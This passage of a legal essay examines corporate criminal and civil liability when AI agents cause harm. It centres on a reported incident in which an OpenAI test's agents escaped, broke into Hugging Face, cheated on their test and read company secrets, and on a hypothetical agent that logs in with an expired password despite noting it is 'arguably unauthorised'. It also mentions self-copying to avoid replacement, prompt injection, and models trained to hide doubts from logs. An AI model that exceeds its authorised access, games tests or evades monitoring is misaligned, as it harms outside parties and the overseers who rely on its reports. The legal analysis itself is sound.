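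This Australian law is the best suited to a company whose written policy differs from what its managers reward. The policy may forbid running tests after an unexplained breach, while everyone knows that delaying a model release would hurt their careers more than breaking the rule. A prosecutor would want to show a jury a reply like the one OpenAI's executives reportedly gave, that tests had to move quickly, although a single email is weak evidence of a company's culture.

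The Australian rule would still be awkward to apply to AI agents. A court can find the guilty state of mind in the company's culture, but an employee, officer or agent of the company must have carried out the forbidden act. "Agent" here almost certainly means a person or another company, not software. Prosecutors would have to argue that the employee who started the test broke into the victim's servers by doing so, despite never having heard of the victim. Australian prosecutors have rarely relied on the culture provisions, so there is little case law to show whether this argument would succeed.

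### Duties to have controls

Legislatures can avoid most of these puzzles by requiring a company to have safeguards and penalising it when they are inadequate. Britain's "failure to prevent" offences partly do this. Parliament created the first, for bribery, in 2010, and added offences for the facilitation of tax evasion in 2017 and fraud in 2023. As Slaughter and May explain, a company is liable when an employee or someone else acting on its behalf commits the crime, unless it had adequate or reasonable procedures to prevent it. Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone senior knew.

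But a company can be guilty of failing to prevent bribery or fraud only if someone pays the bribe or commits the fraud. In the three-team case, none of the staff broke the law, and an AI agent cannot commit an offence. No British failure-to-prevent offence covers breaking into computers either. Even if Parliament created one on the same model, a developer with no safeguards at all could still be innocent, because nobody had committed the underlying crime.

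A duty that applies whether or not anyone commits a crime works better, as the Knight Capital case shows. Knight, a US broker, accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. Since July 2011 a federal rule had required brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to limit the risks of their access to the stock market, including the risk of sending mistaken orders. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), sets out what went wrong.

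Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Two years later it moved the counter that tracked when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 staff began installing new software on eight servers. The software reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg, so it was safe only if the old code was gone. A technician missed one of the servers, and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work.

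From about 8 am on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg and an error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they came in. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began to process customers' orders with the old code. Because the counter no longer worked, the server kept sending orders after it should have stopped. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which started the old code on those too.

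In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into four million trades totaling 397 million shares. Knight unintentionally ended up holding roughly $3.5 billion of shares and owing $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million. The SEC fined Knight $12 million and required it to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

The technician was careless in an ordinary way, and the engineers who had moved the counter seven years earlier could hardly have foreseen the result. The SEC charged only the company. It did not have to prove that anyone intended or foresaw the loss, or even that the loss had occurred. It found that Knight's controls had been inadequate since at least 14 July 2011, more than a year before the loss. It also found that Knight acted "willfully", but this added little, because under US securities law the word can mean merely that a person with a duty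 knows what they are doing. They need not know that it breaks a rule.

Knight was a civil case, and the company settled without admitting or denying the findings, so it is no precedent for holding a company criminally guilty. It is still a good model of what a regulator can prove when no employee acted maliciously, such as a missing second check, an unread alert and the absence of a rule about when to disconnect a faulty system. Hindsight makes such gaps look more obvious than they were, but the rule had told brokers in advance that they needed controls, and Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after staff accidentally used test data in live trading. It fixed that problem without looking for similar ones, much as OpenAI did with its package store.

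A comparable rule for AI tests would apply easily to the three-team developer. A regulator would ask whether the company had a reasonable system for comparing warnings and for stopping a test until someone had explained them. The company could break this rule even if no employee was individually at fault. Lawmakers could attach criminal penalties to serious breaches, as they have for pipelines, but they would have to define the required controls clearly enough that a company could follow them before an accident.

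### Why the hacking statute is hard to use

Prosecutors would first consider the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US statute against hacking. Its most widely applicable offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access, and thereby obtaining information. Three other provisions cover damage. One requires intent to cause the damage. The other two cover damage caused recklessly or even without fault, but only if the person who caused it intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation.

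Recklessness about the break-in itself is therefore not enough. A developer that runs its agents knowing they may well escape takes a serious risk without intending access to anyone's servers. Congress set this limit deliberately in 1986, when it replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the access offence, partly to protect people who stray into someone else's files by mistake. Britain's basic hacking offence similarly requires the offender to know that the access is unauthorised.

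The developer's staff had no criminal intent, because they meant the agents to attack machines that the company had set up for the purpose, which is lawful. A prosecutor might argue that the staff did intend the agents to hack, and that the agents simply hacked the wrong computer. Criminal law sometimes transfers intent in this way, so someone who shoots at one person and kills another is still a murderer. But the shooter in that case already has a criminal intent when firing the shot.

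Wilful blindness can sometimes substitute for knowledge, but only if someone believes that a fact is probably true and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Nobody in the three-team case did this. An executive who suspected that the agents were attacking outsiders and told staff not to look would be at much greater legal risk, but then an employee would be culpable. Collective knowledge would not make the company guilty either, because it combines facts and the statute requires an aim. The remaining argument is that the agents' own purposes count as the company's, which no court has accepted.

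Petrin thinks such gaps exist but are likely rare, because investigators can usually trace harm by AI to a company's failures in design, testing or supervision. This is persuasive for civil claims, where such a failure may be enough. The gap is much wider under the hacking statute, which requires intent. Prosecutors could not establish intent by proving that the developer was careless, and most accidents involving AI agents are likely to involve carelessness at worst.

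Stretching the meaning of intent to close this gap would be a mistake. Security researchers routinely run software that might reach the wrong machine, and a looser statute would expose them to prosecution along with AI developers. A separate offence of running dangerous agents without reasonable controls would describe the developer's fault more accurately. The developer's lawyers could then argue about whether the controls were reasonable, instead of whether a company can intend something that none of its employees intended.

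### What prosecutors are doing in 2026

At least one AI developer, OpenAI, has faced a criminal inquiry this year, over a different kind of harm. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, investigated the company in connection with a shooting at Florida State University. According to WFSU News' *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development* (2026), the state expanded the investigation to consider criminal charges before suing the company on 1 June. Unlike the Hugging Face intrusion, a crime that a user commits with a chatbot's help has an obvious culprit in the user, and prosecutors have to show what connects the company to that person's crime.

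In September, Uthmeier said he would push for criminal penalties for technology companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, as WFSU News reported in *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). Aiding a crime normally requires an intent to help it succeed, which would be hard to find in a company whose chatbot gave a bad answer. A new offence could change that requirement, but it would do little about AI agents that cause harm when no user is committing a crime.

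No criminal inquiry into the intrusion seems to have become public by early December 2026, though prosecutors often keep such inquiries secret. Alabama's subpoena concerns whether OpenAI's safety controls and oversight violated consumer-protection law, according to Kanchwala in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. Delaware's Department of Justice, which had approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company a year earlier, has also served an investigative subpoena, as Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. Consumer-protection law is a sensible place to start, because it generally lets a state challenge misleading claims about safety without proving that anyone meant to break into a computer.

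### Does punishing a company hurt the innocent?

The railroad in the 1909 case argued that a fine on the company was really a fine on its shareholders, who had done nothing wrong. This objection is stronger when no employee is guilty either. Shareholders lose money, staff may lose their jobs, and customers may pay higher prices, all for a crime that no person committed. The usual warning is Arthur Andersen, which had about 28,000 employees in the United States, almost none of whom had anything to do with the alleged crime. The firm collapsed in 2002, and three years later the Supreme Court overturned its conviction because the jury instructions were too loose about guilty intent.

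But Andersen is an unusual case. Its clients were already leaving over its work for the failed energy company Enron, and a convicted firm could not keep auditing public companies. The legal scholar Gabriel Markoff later studied public companies convicted in US federal courts between 2001 and 2010 and found none that failed because of the conviction. Most companies pay the fine and carry on, which raises the opposite worry that a fine may be too small to change anything. Knight's penalty was less than 3% of what it had already lost through its mistake.

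Shareholders have a weaker complaint than employees. They profit when a company saves money by running tests with too few safeguards, and they accept that their shares will lose value if the company has to compensate a victim. Limited liability also means they can lose no more than they invested. None of this applies to an engineer who loses a job because of a decision in another department. But sparing the company can also hurt employees, because prosecutors under pressure to punish somebody may then look harder for an individual to blame. In the three-team case, that would probably be whoever last had a chance to stop the test.

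Courts can reduce the harm to bystanders by choosing penalties that change how the company works. American judges can put a company on probation under an outside monitor, and British judges can order a company convicted of corporate manslaughter to correct the failure that led to the death. For the three-team developer, the most useful order might require one named person to read all three teams' reports and give that person the power to stop a test. This would cost the shareholders little, and no one would have to lose a job.

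## Does the company know what its AI agents know?

Courts usually treat what an employee learns on the job as known to the employer, a rule lawyers call imputation. If a warehouse manager notices that a forklift's brakes are failing, the company cannot defend itself against an injured visitor's claim by saying that the manager never told the directors. The rule gives companies a reason to choose staff carefully and make sure they pass on important information, and it stops directors from protecting the company by staying ignorant. Some American courts add up what several employees know, but even they start with facts that people have learned.

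An AI agent is not an employee. Petrin explains that in agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others, an "agent" has to be a human or a legal entity such as a company. The *Restatement*, an influential summary of American law, classes a computer program as an "instrumentality", a tool that someone acts through, and the law doesn't ask what a tool knew. But AI agents often write out their reasoning as they work, and many of those that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the attack was outside their task. If an employee had written that in an email, a prosecutor would show it to the jury as evidence of what the company knew.

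### An unread note

Suppose an AI developer asks one of its AI agents to compare prices from five suppliers of network cables. Four publish their prices, but the fifth shows them only to customers who log in. The agent finds an old email containing a password that the supplier gave the developer for a free trial, which ended last year. It writes "this is arguably unauthorised" in its log, then signs in, copies the price list and finishes the comparison. The developer stores the log for 90 days, and no human reads it. The supplier later discovers the visit and accuses the developer of knowingly entering its system without permission.

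On a strict reading of current law, the developer did not know what its AI agent had done, because the agent was a tool and no person was aware of its actions. Having a log of those actions is different from knowing what is in it. This could change if a purchasing manager later read the log and used the prices anyway, because a company that knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorised act can become responsible for it as if it had approved the act beforehand.

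Some rules are stricter with companies that do not read their own records. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which American states use for sales and other commercial dealings, a company is treated as having notice of information sent to it from the time the right person would have seen it if the company had reasonable routines for passing it on. This applies even if a supplier's letter is left in the mailroom. A court might treat an AI agent's log in a similar way, but the log would then show only that the developer should have known about the visit, which falls short of the intent that the main US hacking statute requires.

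Courts in recent cases on AI agents have not had to decide whether a company knows what its agents know. In March 2026, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, a federal court in California ordered the AI company Perplexity to stop its shopping agent, Comet, from using customers' Amazon accounts. The court thought Amazon would probably succeed under the hacking statute, since the customers had given permission but Amazon had not. Perplexity, which appealed, had designed Comet to log in to these accounts, so the court could consider the company's own plan without asking what Comet knew. Since January 2026, California has also barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but a claimant who has to prove knowledge or intent must still show who or what had it.

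### The programmer's state of mind

The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) had to decide in *Quoine v B2C2* whose knowledge counts when software makes a contract. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded through an automated program. In April 2017 Quoine failed to make some necessary changes to its systems, and offers to trade began to disappear from the exchange. The exchange then automatically closed some customers' positions by buying the cryptocurrency ether at the best price available. B2C2 offered that price, about 10 bitcoin for one ether, or roughly 250 times the normal rate according to Asia Law Network. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

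Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake about the price and B2C2 knew it. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the court looked at what B2C2's programmer had known. It reasoned that the program was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output) and could therefore only do what its programmer had set it to do. The court ruled for B2C2 because the programmer had included the extreme prices mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and had not foreseen the chain of failures at Quoine.

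Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that four judges formed the majority. The fifth, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning of the trades.

The majority's test is hard to apply to the cable prices. Nobody programmed the AI agent to try an old password, and if the developer ran the same task again, the agent might give up and leave the fifth supplier out. The court asked only whether the programmer had a certain type of mistake in mind and meant to exploit it, because it did not expect programmers to foresee the future. Here, a judge could ask whether the developer's staff both knew that their AI agents sometimes used stray passwords and wanted to profit from this. They may well have known, since METR had published evidence of such behaviour, but it is less clear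 that they wanted to profit from it. Under this test, the developer probably did not know about the visit.

Another part of the ruling is more useful to the supplier. The court also counted anything the programmer, or the person running the program, learned before the contract was made. Someone who discovered a fault and left the program running to exploit it could not plead ignorance. Suppose an engineer at the developer had read a similar note on Monday and let the AI agents keep using old passwords until Wednesday. The engineer's knowledge would count, and ordinary imputation would attribute it to the company. The court also treated wilful blindness as actual knowledge, so the engineer could not avoid this by closing the log after the first line. However, *Quoine* was a contract case, and courts elsewhere do not have to follow it.

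### Reading a company's mind from its systems

Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, thinks courts can stop looking for a particular person's state of mind. Bant's theory of systems intentionality, set out in *Rethinking Corporate Groups* (Bant, 2025), holds that a company has no natural mind, so it shows what it knows and intends through the systems, policies and practices it uses. Bant argues that courts should assume a company knows the critical features of its own systems, because a system that keeps working as designed rarely does so by accident. Under this theory, a company that claims a result was a mistake has to prove it. Missing safeguards and the company's response when something goes wrong both count as part of the system.

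The theory's most important support is the High Court of Australia's decision in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Captain Cook College sold vocational courses that students paid for with government loans. Its outside recruiters sometimes enrolled people who were unsuited to the courses or did not understand what they had joined. While the college had safeguards against this, around half the students withdrew before their fees fell due. After it removed the safeguards, its earnings rose sharply. All seven judges upheld the finding that this was unconscionable conduct, which Australian consumer law prohibits. Ashurst, in *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct*, points out that the college lost even without evidence that its decision-makers wanted students to suffer.

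Only some of the judges relied on Bant's theory. Justice Gordon wrote that corporations "'think' and act through systems". Justice Edelman also reasoned that a court could establish a company's state of mind from its systems, without evidence about responsible individuals. Bant argues that two more judges may have endorsed Gordon's reasoning, but accepts that the court's support was partial and tied to the issues in the case. The court also held the college's acting chief executive liable as an accessory, so it did not have to decide whether a company can know something that none of its people know.

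Bant discusses an earlier case that is closer to the unread note. In 2018 an Australian federal judge ruled against Cornerstone Investment, a training company whose untrained recruiters earned commission for each enrolment. The regulator did not claim that any officer knew about a particular recruiter's misconduct, but the judge still found that the company's arrangements showed "callous indifference" to protecting consumers.

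If an Australian court took this approach to the cable prices, it would look at how the developer had set up its AI agents, and would not count the agent's note as the company's own thought. Bant considers an employee's private thoughts mostly irrelevant if the employee did what the system required, and the same should be true of software. If the agents could use any password they found, and nothing happened when they recorded a doubt, the developer had built a system that carried on when in doubt. One visit to one supplier could still be an error, although the developer would have to prove it. That would be much harder if hundreds of its logs contained similar notes and it had changed nothing.

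This is a good way to judge a pattern of behaviour, but it assumes that a company knows its own system, and that assumption is weaker for AI agents. The managers of a recruitment scheme choose how to pay the recruiters and can predict roughly what will follow. Bant, in *Rethinking Public Responsibility*, also applies the theory to Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that automatically raised unlawful welfare debts, but officials had chosen the calculation it used. AI developers often discover a model's habits only after training it. We can fairly say they know about a habit once it has appeared in their own tests, but before that, applying the theory could mean attributing to them an intention they never had.

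### Treating an AI agent as an employee

In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), the American law professor Mihailis Diamantis warned that companies would become increasingly immune from liability as they replaced staff with software, because courts look for a company's state of mind in its employees. Diamantis's *Employed Algorithms* (2022) proposes to solve this by treating some software as employees. An algorithm is "employed" if a company has substantial control over it and gets substantial benefits from it. If it causes civil or criminal harm, the company would be liable just as it would be for a human employee.

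The price-comparing AI agent easily meets both conditions. The developer trained it and can switch it off, and the developer got the comparison it wanted. The unread note would then matter about as much as an employee's email, so this is the most promising answer so far for the supplier.

But the supplier would still have to show what the note proves. If a human employee had written "this is arguably unauthorised", it would show that they saw a risk and took it, which is closer to recklessness than to knowledge. A lawyer might write the same words about something that turned out to be legal. A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to why it acted, because it sometimes omits what influenced the model or includes reasons that played no part. The note is therefore not conclusive, but it is still evidence, and often better evidence than a human employee leaves behind.

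Petrin also objects that, even if courts accepted AI systems as legal agents, a claimant would have to show that the system met every element of the wrong and was acting within its assigned tasks. In May 2026, Petrin saw no sign that courts or legislatures were moving towards accepting AI systems as agents. Diamantis has also acknowledged that such a rule is hard to design. *Vicarious Liability for AI* (Diamantis, 2023) lists criteria that any model of employer-style liability for AI should meet, and finds that most of the available models fail them.

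### Judging the people instead

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin recommend that courts presume, where necessary, that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They see no point in searching for an intention that the software does not have. When a law requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, they would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably. They also argue that a company should not get a lower duty of care by using an AI agent to do a person's job.

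Ayres and Balkin's argument depends on why courts ask what a defendant actually thought. They believe the best reason is to protect human liberty. People who fear that a court will misjudge their honest remarks may say nothing, so American law makes it hard to punish speech without a guilty state of mind. An AI program has no liberty to protect, and the threat of a lawsuit does not frighten it.

This would make the supplier's case depend on the developer's precautions rather than on what the AI agent knew. The developer could have cancelled old passwords when trials ended, or told its AI agents to stop and ask a person when they were unsure whether they had permission. It could also have run a program that searched the agents' logs for signs of unauthorised access, as OpenAI already did for most of its internal coding agents. The developer would probably lose unless it had a good reason for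 doing none of this.

This is the most practical answer for civil claims, but the argument about liberty is less convincing in criminal law because, even if software does not fear prosecution, the engineers who run it do, and so do the security researchers whom a looser hacking law would put at risk. Ayres and Balkin work through two examples, defamation and copyright infringement, and focus on civil liability in both.

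### When an AI agent works against the company

If a court treated an AI agent as an employee, the developer's lawyers might rely on the adverse-interest exception, under which a disloyal agent's knowledge is not imputed to the principal (the person or company the agent represents). For example, when a bookkeeper steals from an employer, courts do not treat the employer as knowing about the theft, because the bookkeeper is unlikely to report it. Under the *Restatement*, the exception applies when an agent acts against the principal and intends to serve only the agent's own purposes or someone else's.

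Courts interpret the exception narrowly. New York's highest court held in *Kirschner v KPMG* (2010) that it applies only if the agent has "totally abandoned" the principal's interests. Executives at Refco, a financial broker, had hidden its losses, and the company collapsed when the losses became public. A trustee suing on behalf of Refco's creditors asked the court to broaden the exception so that the executives' knowledge would not count as Refco's. The court refused, reasoning that a fraud that keeps a company in business benefits the company, even if the fraud later destroys it.

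The price-comparing AI agent does not fit the exception, since it was working for the developer throughout. It resembles the hotel buyer whose threats to a supplier made Hilton guilty even though he had disobeyed orders. The AI agents in the Hugging Face attack are a harder case. They were trying to cheat on a test, which would have deprived OpenAI of an accurate result, and some later read OpenAI's own secrets. But they were pursuing a high score, the goal OpenAI's staff had given them. Similarly, an employee who fakes results to meet a manager's target is dishonest but has not abandoned the employer's interests as a thief has.

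An AI agent that secretly copied itself to an outside server to avoid being replaced would come closer to fitting the exception. To use it, the developer would have to argue that its software had purposes of its own, which would be awkward if it had told the same court that the software was only a tool. If the agent is only a tool, the developer does not need the exception, because the agent has no knowledge to impute to the developer.

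The exception fits best when an outsider takes control of an AI agent. Attackers can hide instructions in a web page or an email, and an agent that reads them may follow them. If the agent then sends the developer's files to the attacker, it is acting entirely for someone else, much as a bribed employee would. The developer could still be at fault for leaving the agent open to such an attack.

The exception exists partly because disloyal people hide what they know. An AI agent that writes its doubts in the company's own log has not hidden them, so this reason mostly does not apply unless the agent deleted or falsified the log. As of early December 2026, courts do not seem to have applied the exception to an AI agent, and the Australian recruitment cases suggest that a developer should not rely on it. In one, the judge said that recruiters' misconduct could be part of the company's system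 even if it did not legally count as the company's own conduct.

### Should unread logs count?

A developer's staff cannot read everything its AI agents write, and failing to read one note among tens of thousands is not wilful blindness. But the developer might be wilfully blind if it switched off a monitor because the warnings had begun to worry its lawyers.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would extend wilful blindness further, arguing that courts may infer guilty knowledge when a company deliberately declines to run available tests of how an opaque AI system behaves under stress. This seems right when a developer suspects a problem and avoids the test that would confirm it, but it goes too far when the developer has not thought of the test, because it is then not avoiding confirmation of a suspicion.

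Gervais and Nay also propose five factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. These are how independently it acts, how persistently it pursues a goal, whether it leads people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting is. The price-comparing AI agent chose its own method and kept going when it met an obstacle, so the first two factors favour the supplier. But Gervais and Nay accept that the same conduct could count as intentional in a civil case and not in a criminal one, and they want any criminal blame to fall on the people who took an unjustifiable risk in using the system.

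If the law counted every unread note as knowledge, developers could protect themselves by keeping no logs. Gervais and Nay propose a partial remedy of requiring logs and letting courts draw unfavourable conclusions when a company cannot reconstruct what its AI system did. But a developer could also train its models to stop writing down their doubts. This would be much harder to detect, because the logs would look like those of an AI agent that had behaved well.

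A better rule would treat a developer as having notice of whatever reasonable monitoring would have found, from the time it would have found it. This is the same logic as with the letter in the mailroom. The rule should apply to civil claims, but such notice should not serve as proof of criminal intent. Laws that set deadlines for reporting incidents may need their own definition of knowledge. In the cable price case, a monitor could have flagged the note within minutes, and someone could have deleted the price list and told the supplier before the purchasing team opened the comparison.

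## Who pays when no employee was careless?

Someone who has suffered a loss can ask a civil court to make another party pay for it. The claimant has to show only that their case is more likely true than not, a much lower standard than in a criminal trial, and many civil claims do not require a guilty mind. But if nobody at an AI developer was even careless, the claimant needs a claim that does not depend on any employee's fault.

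In the invented case, an AI agent deleted the hosting firm's database. Suppose the firm lost $2 million and the developer never promised to cover such losses. A judge finds that the employee who shared the password, the one who removed the network filter and the one who let the run continue all took reasonable care. The firm's options range from showing that the developer itself was careless to bringing claims that don't require carelessness.

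### Negligence by the company itself

A defendant is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and so harms someone it had a duty to protect. A company can be negligent in its own right, for example if it has no safety system because it never asked any employee to set one up.

American lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank. The employee who looked after the barge had been ashore for most of a day. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that omitting a precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. If a precaution removes only part of the risk, the comparison is between B and that part.

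This example of a monitoring system uses invented numbers. Given what the platform engineer knew, sharing a password had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $2 million loss, an expected loss of $200. Setting up separate accounts would have taken a day and cost $1,000, more than the expected loss, so sharing the password was reasonable.

But the developer's staff take about 500 shortcuts like this a year, with a combined expected loss of $100,000. Avoiding them all would cost $500,000, which is more than the loss itself. A program that cuts off agents when they log in to other companies' systems would cost $40,000 a year and prevent $80,000 of the expected loss. By Hand's formula, the company was negligent not to have the program, even though every employee was right to take the shortcut. This is because the company runs the risk of all 500 shortcuts, while each employee deals with only a few.

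The result depends heavily on the probability. If the chance were 1 in 30,000, the monitor would save only about $27,000 a year, and the company could reasonably do without it. Nobody can measure such small chances accurately, and jurors must estimate them already knowing that the accident happened. Earlier warnings are therefore important evidence. Once agents had seized administrator rights over an OpenAI server, OpenAI could no longer treat another escape as a 1 in 10,000 event.

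Jurors rarely do this arithmetic. They ask what a reasonably careful company would have done, and industry custom influences their answer but doesn't settle it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. An AI developer therefore cannot win just by showing that its competitors did not monitor their tests either.

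Negligence can still be hard to prove. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo points out that norms for reasonable AI safety are still emerging. Another law professor, Anat Lior, replies that courts don't always need to look inside an AI system. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. A court might also infer fault from an agent's presence on a stranger's server. The developer would answer that METR found agents overreaching at all four companies it studied, so an intrusion doesn't prove unusual carelessness.

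The hosting firm may also struggle to recover its losses because courts often refuse damages for negligence that causes only financial loss, without injury or damage to property. In 2019 the California Supreme Court applied this rule to stop local businesses from claiming income they lost after a large gas leak near Los Angeles. Courts have not settled whether deleted data counts as damaged property. The firm might avoid the rule because it had worked with the developer before, but its customers, who had no such relationship, probably could not.

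Even when negligence law works as intended, some victims get nothing. With the monitor in place, the shortcuts would still cause one $2 million loss every hundred years on average, or $20,000 a year. The developer would not be negligent for refusing to spend another $30,000 a year to prevent it, so the hosting firm would bear the loss. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk from AI agents. Negligence is adequate for making developers buy the first monitor, but it does not compensate victims of the remaining accidents.

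### Paying for someone else's wrong

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, however careful the employer was. The claimant doesn't always have to identify the employee, but an employee must have committed a wrong. None of the three employees here did, so the hosting firm has no claim under vicarious liability.

This would change if courts treated some software as employees, as Mihailis Diamantis has proposed. They could then judge the software as they would a person who logged in to another firm's server without permission and deleted a database to make room. That person would be liable, so the developer would pay, with or without a monitor.

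The main argument for this is that the developer would have to count the remaining $20,000 a year as a cost of running agents. It might run fewer of them, or keep them away from passwords when the work isn't worth the risk. A negligence rule gives it no reason to do either once it has bought the monitor.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a wrong by an agent. An agent may be more careful than any person at one task and make a mistake at the next that no person would make. A court that always compared it with a human employee would make developers pay for strange errors that they could not have prevented. This difficulty matters less for computer break-ins, because the rule against entering other people's computers is easy to apply to both agents and people. It would matter more for work that people have never done, such as coordinating a thousand copies of oneself.

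### Is a model under test a product?

A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took all reasonable care in making it. The California Supreme Court adopted this rule in 1963, partly so that manufacturers, rather than injured people who could not protect themselves, would bear the cost of injuries. The court later let bystanders sue too, so it would not matter that the hosting firm never bought the agent.

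The firm would have to show that the model was a defective product, and American courts disagree about whether software is a product. The rule also applies only to products that a company has put on the market. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mostly on an unreleased research model, without the safeguards that OpenAI's customers get. OpenAI could compare itself to a carmaker that may have been negligent in letting a prototype leave the test track and hit a neighbour's barn, but has not sold a defective car.

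Product liability therefore helps claimants least when a model is most dangerous, before the developer has finished its safeguards. The rule makes sense for consumer goods, whose price can include the cost of injuries, but less sense for a developer that tests a model privately and expects to earn the cost back from later products.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software and AI systems as products. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants can ask a court to order the company to disclose evidence, and the court can presume a defect if the company refuses. The directive also covers destroyed data, unless the owner used it for professional purposes.

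It would not help the hosting firm, because only individuals can claim under it, and the orders were business data. It also excludes a product that the company has neither placed on the market nor "put into service", meaning first used in the EU in the course of commercial activity. A developer that tests a model only on computers in California has done neither. If it ran the test in an Irish data centre, a claimant could argue that the test was the first use, though an experiment would not normally be called a service.

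A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, would have been more useful to businesses. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to cover claims based on fault. In some cases it would have let courts presume that a company's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output, so the claimant would not have had to trace that connection through the model. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. If an AI agent damages a European business's servers, the business still has to rely mainly on national negligence law.

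### Dangerous activities

Some activities are so dangerous that the people who carry them out must pay for the harm even if they took every precaution. This rule comes from *Rylands v Fletcher*, an 1868 House of Lords decision. A mill owner hired engineers to build a reservoir, and the water burst through old mine shafts into a neighbour's mine. The owner had not been personally careless, but he was liable because he kept something on his land that was likely to do damage if it escaped.

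American courts impose strict liability, which doesn't require carelessness, for blasting and storing explosives. They usually ask whether an activity is uncommon and carries a high risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Few companies test how well AI agents can hack with their safety filters off, and the main danger of doing so is that something gets out, a little like water from a reservoir. But a deleted database may not count as physical harm, and Calo thinks courts that regard AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law.

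A developer's defence against negligence could weaken its defence against strict liability. If it argues that no reasonable precaution would have stopped its agents, it comes close to describing an abnormally dangerous activity. But if OpenAI is right that its current monitoring would have caught the agents in time, reasonable care can largely control the risk, and the claim belongs in negligence.

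Legislatures could adopt strict liability only for tests in which staff remove the safeguards from a model that can break into computers. The developer chooses when to run such a test and benefits from the results, while the victims do not know it is happening. Applying the rule to all AI agents would be harder to justify, because it would make a small shop pay for every mistake by its booking assistant. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a broader proposal from senators of both parties to hold the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable for the models' misuse.

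### Public nuisance and California's lawsuit

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the community shares, such as the use of a road or a river. The state can sue to stop it without showing that any particular person lost money. California officials used this claim against companies that had sold lead paint, and in 2017 an appeals court upheld an order making three of them pay to remove hazards from older homes. But the court relied on evidence that the companies had promoted the paint knowing it was dangerous, so a nuisance claim can require more fault than negligence does. Courts in other states have been less receptive. In 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court refused to treat a drug company's marketing of opioids as a public nuisance.

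On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by testing its models without adequate safeguards, and misled the public about how safely it tested them. Neither law requires the state to identify a careless employee.

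Bonta calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Courts usually require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the particular victim. A break-in was foreseeable because OpenAI was testing how well the models could break into computers.

According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state also alleges that OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities. This may be the state's best argument. Experts hired by each side can disagree about what a reasonable developer would do, but OpenAI will find it hard to argue that a precaution required by its own policy was unreasonable.

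California says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The targets included the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites, according to Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026).

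The number of incidents is limited evidence that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable. The California Attorney General states that OpenAI and others identified similar attacks only after that one, and incidents that nobody had noticed could not have warned anyone. The number is better evidence of poor monitoring. Its significance also depends on what OpenAI counted as losing control, which could range from an agent reading a forbidden web page to a serious break-in.

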